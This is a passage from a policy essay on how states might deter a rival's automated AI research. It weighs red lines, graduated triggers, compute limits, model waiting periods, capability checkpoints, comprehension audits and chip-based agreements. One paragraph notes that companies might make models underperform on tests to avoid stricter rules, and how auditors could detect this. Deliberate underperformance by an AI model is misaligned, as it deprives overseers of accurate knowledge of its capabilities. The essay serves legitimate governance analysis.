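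A red line at full autonomy is unnecessary in the Amdahl's law model and could cause a pointless attack in the fizzle model. It works worst in the expanding pie model, where research could speed up many times over without crossing the line because people would remain central to it. The explosion model is the only one in which AI research would cross the line before becoming dangerous, and even then much of the acceleration could happen before the crossing.

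CSET adds a reason to expect some delay between automated research and military power. AI systems that excel at AI research may still need data and experiments from other fields before they can do much in those fields. Workshop participants disagreed about how long this would take, and some found it self-evident that a system able to do AI research would be good at most other things too.

### Whether a rival would respond to the total

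The fifth premise is the hardest to justify in principle. A defender can forecast where the trend leads and act before the end, as the defender in the back-loaded campaign did, instead of judging each step separately. Hendrycks and Khoja compare their scheme to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, in which the United States acted against a gradual program without waiting for a finished bomb. Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, answers with North Korea, which correctly gambled that nobody would escalate far enough to stop it. He thinks states might fail to see what a rival was doing, or might see it and be tempted to pretend it was not a big deal.

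Delaney's estimates suggest that small steps are only part of the problem. His first two premises, that China expects to be disempowered and that it then delays American AI by at least six months, together have a 42% chance of being true. An effective Chinese response is therefore less likely than not, although the remaining 58% includes attacks that cause shorter delays. Delaney's doubts come partly from the unclear red line, but he also thinks that China may fear escalation, expect to catch up, or find it unthinkable to bomb another country's civilian datacentres. Even if a perfect red line removed all these doubts, his overall prediction, which also requires the United States to back down, would rise only from 25% to 42%.

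His other doubts might fade as the danger grew. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change once officials understand the implications of superintelligence, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also think the challenger's conduct would become clearer over time. A state that carried on despite limited attacks, refused to negotiate and hardened its datacentres would give its rivals ample evidence that its intentions were belligerent.

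But Mazarr recommends that the United States disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure to keep the peace, so that nobody could expect to gain from striking first. China would then see conduct that Hendrycks and Khoja treat as proof of hostility, even though the United States was following advice on how to avoid a war. Each delay could therefore give China a stronger reason to attack, while hardening would make the attack less likely to succeed.

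The evidence might also not arrive in time. CSET found that workshop participants who expected rapid progress and those who expected a plateau could each explain away evidence against their view. When AI fails at some task, those who expect a plateau see a lasting bottleneck, while those who expect rapid progress think better software will soon fix the problem. If AI takes over many tasks, the second group sees a sign that explosive progress is near, and the first thinks the easy tasks are running out. Analysts in a foreign intelligence service could have the same argument with much poorer data.

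CSET arranges AI research on a ladder, from engineering through conducting experiments and generating ideas to strategy and leadership. Full automation requires AI to reach the top rungs, but clear data about them may not appear until shortly before full automation happens. CSET therefore suggests tracking how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs as a partial substitute. By the autumn of 2026, AI was doing much of the work on the lower rungs, while people still set the direction. An observer could conclude that AI had climbed quickly, but could not tell how long the remaining rungs would take.

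A defender in this position might act too early instead of too late. The RAND researchers feared that rivals would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes how this could escalate, as each side considers attacking because it expects the other to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could cause such miscalculations, but blame the race for superintelligence rather than their proposal. They think Russia, with its weak AI industry, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

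Gradual automation defeats a red line at full autonomy if the defender waits to act until no people are left in the research process. A defender that acts on a forecast might still be able to enforce the line, but it has to risk a conflict over something that has not happened yet and that its own experts may not agree is coming.

### What governments have said and done

In April 2025, Abecassis asked why states were not already going beyond export controls and using threats or sabotage to stop each other's AI progress. As of early December 2026, no government was publicly known to have made a threat over the rising automation of AI research. Covert sabotage could have happened without becoming public.

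The closest thing to a warning came from Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a think tank. *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) reports that he told a conference in Malaysia, "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance." Gao does not speak for the Chinese government, and he was talking about dominance in general. He proposed open-source AI, rather than sabotage, as the remedy.

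Official statements from the US and China have mostly treated AI as a danger to manage at home or discuss with each other. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic researchers were warning about. After a September summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, Trump dismissed calls for brakes on AI, but the White House said the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Advance.hr's *Trump odbacuje kočnicu za AI, a Kini nudi samo kanal za incidente* (2026) describes the channel as still unsettled.

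The two leaders met again in November, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails". According to Thibodeau, China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. A few days before the meeting, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, had warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. It did not call for slowing AI development, let alone threaten anyone who continued.

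This silence could mean that China has let pass a series of small changes it would have resisted if they had come all at once. But China may also expect to keep up, or may not believe that a recursion would leave it defenceless. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that, according to most reports, Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which the spread and use of AI mattered as much as having the best model. Thibodeau's impression is that Chinese AI companies are beginning to take human-level AI seriously, but not superintelligence. If Chinese officials think the same way, they have not drawn a red line for the United States to approach.

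## Triggers designed to resist small steps

A defender that does not want to wait until people no longer take part in the research can choose a different trigger. Strategists have four main remedies for salami tactics: answering small steps with small responses, judging the accumulated change instead of the latest act, placing tripwires that force an open decision, and drawing the line earlier, at something easy to see.

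### Remedies from conventional strategy

An article from the Center for European Policy Analysis recommends answering salami tactics in kind. The defender takes something small from the challenger at a place of its own choosing instead of fighting over a particular incident. Even a small response has to be one the defender can keep up. In 2022 Lithuania tried to restrict the transit of sanctioned goods to Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave surrounded by NATO countries, but it backed down under pressure.

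A government could similarly tighten its export rules a little each time a foreign laboratory handed another kind of work to AI. The government would have to notice each handover soon after it happened, and the laboratory would have to understand why the rules had tightened. Neither is likely when AI's share of the work grows by a few percentage points a month.

A defender who judges the accumulated change does not need to catch each step. CEPA's example of failing to do this is the South China Sea, where China fortified uninhabited reefs over a decade. The United States had many chances to intervene and, in CEPA's view, chose not to until it was too late. After Germany occupied Prague in March 1939, Britain stopped weighing each German demand separately and guaranteed Poland's independence. Germany invaded Poland anyway, perhaps because Britain's earlier concessions had made the guarantee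 hard to believe. For AI research, a defender would compare a laboratory's current state with its state a year earlier, which requires measuring both in the same way.

A tripwire is a small force that a challenger must attack to get past. At the end of 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, an article in The American Interest described proposals to move troops to exposed allies such as Poland. Russia has not invaded a NATO member since, though the troops may not be the reason. Smaller violations continued. CEPA mentions a Russian helicopter in Estonian airspace and a Russian strike on a Ukrainian port that broke windows in a Romanian hamlet.

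The closest equivalent in AI may be outside evaluators who work inside a laboratory. The laboratory would have to expel them to escape their scrutiny completely, and a rival government could probably find out. But the laboratory could also withhold one document at a time, so the rival would have to observe whether the evaluators still had their original access.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 set an early, visible line, although it was an agreement and not a threat. It banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having any ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, so inspectors did not have to judge what a missile was for. The two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. The treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of developing a forbidden missile. In AI, the equivalent visible objects would be chips, chip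 factories and datacentres.

The American Interest warns that deterrence becomes harder to restore the longer a violation goes unanswered. This favours triggers that give an early signal, even if the first response is mild.

### A trigger on twelve months of change

Suppose a rival's trigger is that the share of research tasks led by AI rises by 20 percentage points within any twelve months. At Anthropic, this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The table starts at 1% and fills in the months between by assuming either that the share rose by the same number of points each month or that it grew by the same percentage each month.

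| Month in 2026 | Equal steps | Equal percentage growth |
|---|---|---|
| February | 1% | 1% |
| March | 5% | 2% |
| April | 9% | 3% |
| May | 14% | 5% |
| June | 18% | 9% |
| July | 22% | 15% |
| August | 26% | 26% |

The total rise passes 20 points in July if each month adds the same number of points, and in August if the monthly growth rate is constant. No single month adds more than 11 points, so a rival that applied the 20-point limit to each month separately would never respond. A trigger set at full autonomy would not have fired either, because none of the work had reached that level.

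The rival would have learned of the change in September, when Anthropic published the figure. By then the share could have been about 30% or 45%, depending on which pattern continued. The rival would have learned late, but people would still have been closely involved in more than half of the work.

A laboratory could avoid this trigger by adding 19 points a year, which would take it from 1% to 96% in five years. The trigger would limit how quickly small steps could add up but would not stop them, which may be enough for a rival that mainly needs time to catch up. Counting from a fixed date instead of over the last twelve months would prevent the laboratory from avoiding the trigger this way. But the laboratory would then cross the limit eventually, however slowly it moved, and the rival would have to respond or choose a new limit.

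False alarms are a serious problem. So much of Anthropic's work was just below the "leads" level that a slightly better model could have pushed the share far past the limit with little effect on the pace of research. A rival could reduce such errors by also requiring evidence that progress had accelerated. But METR, which estimated that the pace at Anthropic had nearly doubled, also gave alternative estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so a rival that required a doubling could not have told whether the condition was met. The second condition would also have let the laboratory avoid the trigger by keeping either measure below its limit.

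The share is also easy to manipulate. A laboratory could have a person formally direct a task that AI already led, or add minor human tasks to the list. It would not need to falsify anything, because the line between "collaborates" and "leads" is a matter of judgement. In Anthropic's case a Claude model made that judgement, so a rival using the figure would have to trust the laboratory's own AI.

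A threshold of 20 points is as arbitrary as a 20% limit on uranium enrichment, but this matters less if the responses are graduated. A government might demand an explanation at 20 points, restrict exports at 40, and consider sabotage only at 60. Because the first response is mild, a false alarm does little harm, and the laboratory has a chance to show that the figure is misleading. The disadvantage of publishing the schedule is that the laboratory knows in advance how the government will respond to each step. It will carry on if it values the next 20 points more than the exports it would lose.

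The response to a trigger can be an incentive rather than a punishment. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has proposed thresholds for the kinds of automated research most likely to pose severe risks. Crossing one would bring incentives for the laboratory to move computing power and staff from that research to new applications of AI, or to making further automation safer. This would sacrifice less useful work than a halt, but it would be less reassuring to a rival that feared defeat, because the laboratory would keep its existing gains.

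### Limits on research computing

In *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026), Eli Lifland and three colleagues proposed rules for American AI companies. The simplest is a temporary ban on improving frontier models. A longer-lasting option would require each company to spend at least 70% of its computing power on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose results it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access to the company would check how it used its chips.

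A rule like this applies whether people or AI did the research. A laboratory could automate all of its research but would still have to do it with a twentieth of its chips. However, limiting research to a smaller share of the chips slows it by less than one might expect.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts in every scientific field. Without limits, a laboratory spends half its computing power on capability research and needs 18 months. Total computing power doubles every six months, and the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing power behind it, so quadrupling the computing power only doubles the pace at a given level of capability. If a rule cuts research computing to a fraction f of what it would otherwise have been, these assumptions give a duration in months of

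12 × log₂(1 + 1.83/√f)

| Share of chips used for capability research | f | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 18 months |
| 25% | 0.5 | 22 months |
| 10% | 0.2 | 28 months |
| 5% | 0.1 | 33 months |

The second row matches the result in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), where halving research delays completion by 4.1 months. Cutting it by nine-tenths less than doubles the duration, partly because of the square root and partly because the rule limits a share of a growing total. If computing power doubles every six months, 5% of it will equal today's 50% after about 20 months. A company could therefore obey the rule while its research computing rose tenfold. A cap on the absolute amount would prevent this, but it would become stricter every year relative to the company's size.

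These durations depend on a single scenario, and nobody has measured how research responds to such a large cut. AI Futures Project also points out that with a constant share, most of the extra time comes early, when AI is less capable. It would prefer to slow down later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems could do more useful safety research.

Companies could get around the limit in several ways, such as generating large amounts of training data before the rule took effect, or having a customer generate the data and sell it back. AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on what customers do with their models. Another problem is that much safety research also makes models more capable. The proposed solution is to require publication, so that a company that used its safety allocation to improve its models would pay for the work and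 share the results with its competitors. However, safety researchers may avoid testing a company's best methods if they have to publish them, which would make their work less relevant. The proposal is to start with a 5% minimum for safety and raise it only if the arrangement works.

### Waiting periods

Another option in the proposal would let a company use a model for research only if the model had finished training at least a certain time earlier, perhaps nine months. The CSET report describes companies often using new models for internal research before releasing them. Under this rule, the public would probably see a model before it began to help build its successors instead.

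A fixed waiting period has more effect when progress is faster. At the ordinary pace, a nine-month-old model is nine months behind the frontier. If progress were ten times as fast, it would be behind by seven and a half years of ordinary progress. The waiting period is only a small burden if predictions of rapid self-improvement are wrong, so AI Futures Project hopes that sceptics could accept it.

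On 30 November 2026 Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). This is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei had recommended. He said that the company might lengthen the wait and that even a limited delay would stop a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

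If a new generation took 90 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 16%, and by less in practice because older models could keep working. A 60-day wait could lengthen it by two-thirds, and a 90-day wait could double it. If a generation took 30 days, even a 14-day wait could lengthen the cycle by almost half.

A rule triggered by the date a model finished training would have to say which later updates reset that date, because developers can keep improving a model after its main training. They could, for example, keep an old model and update it every week. Auditors would also have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Without the exemptions, the rule would also hold back useful safety work.

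A foreign government would find it very hard to detect a breach, because the same chips can run the old model or the new one. But it could see whether the other country had a law requiring the wait and whether inspectors enforced it. Repealing the law would be a distinct public act, which makes it a better trigger than anything the laboratory does inside its datacentres.

### Capability checkpoints

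Amodei had made a broader proposal in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls for three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where there were legal obstacles. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

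Bodkin and colleagues say the plan includes capability checkpoints. When models reach a set level of capability, the company must show that it has aligned and safeguarded them before it goes further. Gradual progress doesn't avoid a checkpoint, because the requirement depends on the level reached and not on the size of the last step.

The difficulty is choosing the levels. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses "tripwire" for an AI capability that should bring strong precautions, and suggests that a good one should meet five criteria:

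- There is a plausible account of how the capability could cause harm.
- Reducing the risk could require difficult precautions. If the precautions are cheap, developers can simply take them now.
- The possible damage is very high, for example a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in losses or a smaller but real chance of more than $100 billion.
- The description is specific enough to guide the design of tests.
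- The capability might appear fairly soon.

The ability to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research is one of his six candidate tripwires. He pairs each with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that someone could in principle run within a year or so. Easy tests can provide reassurance while models fail them, but they stop being informative once models pass. If a model also passes the hardest practical test, nobody can show that it lacks the dangerous capability, and the developer should act as though it may have it. Such a test would have helped Anthropic in February 2026, when it relied mainly on a staff survey to assess Opus 4.6.

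Karnofsky's criteria are for commitments a developer makes about its own models. A rival state also needs the test results, but it cannot run the tests on a model it does not have. Companies might also make their models underperform to avoid stricter rules. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the models extra training on research tasks and searching the company's records for attempts to hide abilities, both of which require inside access.

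In November Amodei expanded the plan into an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess risks and accept tests, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself, to keep the process from becoming fully recursive, and would slow frontier development as a whole. Responding to the September essay, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) had already asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A foreign rival has even more reason to ask this, because a limit that suits the leading company may simply preserve its lead.

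AI Futures Project considers a direct limit on risk the best regime if governments can make it work. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's continuing operations, and the company would have to stay below a ceiling such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. Small steps could not get around such a limit, because it applies to the total danger. But the limit would depend entirely on the assessors' judgement. AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies would press the assessors for low estimates and that a government could abuse the system to punish a company it disliked.

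### Comprehension audits

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield would test something else, whether people still understand the research they are responsible for. Their audits would work as follows:

1. Independent auditors spend an extended period inside the laboratory, learning its systems and following its work.
2. They choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment, a change to the training recipe or a new dataset. They select some at random and others because people seem to have paid little attention. The people responsible do not know about the choice while the auditors prepare.
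3. The auditors call those people to a meeting at short notice, lasting perhaps 90 minutes. Contributors may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers.
4. They have to explain the design, how the software behaves and fails, and why they made the decisions they did. They also need a good grasp of the main findings and of how they analysed the results. Different people can answer different questions, but someone has to understand each important aspect. Nobody has to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, which remain largely unknown.
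5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A single critical gap is enough for a failure. The contributors can appeal, but any restrictions stay in place meanwhile.
6. After a failure, the laboratory must pause development of that contribution and the release of every system that depends on it, including for internal use, until auditors have verified that someone understands it. Repeated failures suspend the whole unit's authority to release anything and require it to withdraw affected releases.

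The audits replace a question of degree with a pass-or-fail test. A laboratory may go from 80% to 99% AI-written code without any step that looks important, but it would fail an audit if its staff could not explain the work. The person in the earlier example who approves every training run without reading anything would fail.

Sampling also suits a problem that develops gradually. If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. When a quarter would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding one. When only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. A small number of audits would therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding, but could easily miss its beginning.

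There is some evidence that attention is declining. Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes in more than 2,000 open-source AI repositories. By June 2026, human reviewers made 36% as many comments per line on changes known to involve AI as they had on code in early 2024. The rate for other changes also fell to 46% of the early 2024 level, so AI authorship alone does not explain the decline. The code may also have needed fewer comments.

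The test could erode in small steps. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition might lead laboratories to gradually weaken the audits, and recommend external mandates, independent auditors and public reports. Some of the erosion could happen without anyone changing a rule. Auditors have to judge what counts as "minimal acceptable understanding", and they may accept less as work becomes more complicated. The rubric does not require contributors to understand deep learning better than the industry generally does, so the most it can require would fall if the whole industry understood less. A contribution can also grow to include the work of hundreds of agents without any increase in the meeting's 90-minute length.

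Auditors could look for such drift by regrading recordings of old meetings alongside new ones. The proposal already requires laboratories to keep records of the meetings, and it calls for rotating auditors and comparing their grades. Contributors may still cram, although short notice and unexpected follow-up questions make this harder. Auditors who rely on a laboratory for income or access may also hesitate to fail it.

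Nobody has tried the audits at a frontier laboratory. A suggested pilot of 22 audits over three months would take about 1,000 auditor hours and 150 staff hours, not counting setup. Failed audits would be a larger burden, because they could delay a sound and useful result when nobody could explain how AI had produced it.

A laboratory could pass every audit while its research ran several times as fast as before, so the audits address the danger of losing control far better than the danger of falling behind a rival. A rival would also need to trust auditors who work inside a foreign company and report mainly to its leaders and regulators.

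### Earlier lines on chips

Abecassis ends his MIRI essay by recommending a much earlier red line, at the fabrication of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacentres. The defender would try to prevent advanced AI development altogether instead of identifying a dangerous point within it. Chip factories and large datacentres are far easier to monitor than a change in who approves an experiment. This approach would delay some of AI's benefits.

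*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban new training runs using more than 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Countries would locate existing chips and track new ones, and no one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

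The limit on chips supports the limits on training. If each H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations per second, a hidden cluster of 16 would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations and about two years to reach the ban at 10^24.

Even this line would allow more capable systems as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then in two years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 9 × 10^24 today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. That brings back some of the original difficulty, because inspectors would have to tell forbidden research from permitted research. People can also develop ideas without a datacentre, and existing AI systems could help them.

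A second difficulty is that companies have already exceeded the limit. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much computing as the ban would allow, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. The agreement would permit continued use of existing models but forbid new ones of that size. To enforce this by threats alone, a state would have to demand that its rival give up a whole industry, which is much harder than deterring the rival's next step. The United States faced the same problem when it objected to islands that China had already built.

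False alarms would be common if a government treated every large datacentre as a violation, since most chips have ordinary commercial uses. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, end the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and create some risk of authoritarian misuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence built with current methods could lead to human extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely would probably think the line is drawn far too early.

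### Disclosure and verification

Triggers based on a laboratory's own figures penalise openness. Under the 20-point rule, Anthropic would have attracted a response by publishing its numbers, while a laboratory that automated just as quickly but published nothing would not have. Other companies would learn to stop publishing. A defender could treat silence as a violation, but it would then threaten laboratories that were only keeping ordinary commercial secrets. Triggers based on chips avoid this problem because a defender can observe datacentres without the company's help, though it would learn much less from them about how the research is done.

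A verified agreement would give laboratories a reason to share information, since each would learn about the others in return. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. One company could pause immediately, but that would mostly change which company was ahead.

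Anthropic gives several reasons why verification is hard. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and their inputs are general-purpose, so possessing them proves little. Developers also have an enormous incentive to cheat, because one that secretly continued while the others stopped could take the lead. Detecting a violation is easier than proving that everyone is complying, but even detection is harder for AI than for other technologies. Arms-control regimes such as the one for intermediate-range missiles took decades to build, and Anthropic does not think the world has that long.

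The parties would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Any of the triggers above could start one, and a mistaken pause would be less dangerous than a mistaken attack. But Anthropic's support is conditional, and in his November essay Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.
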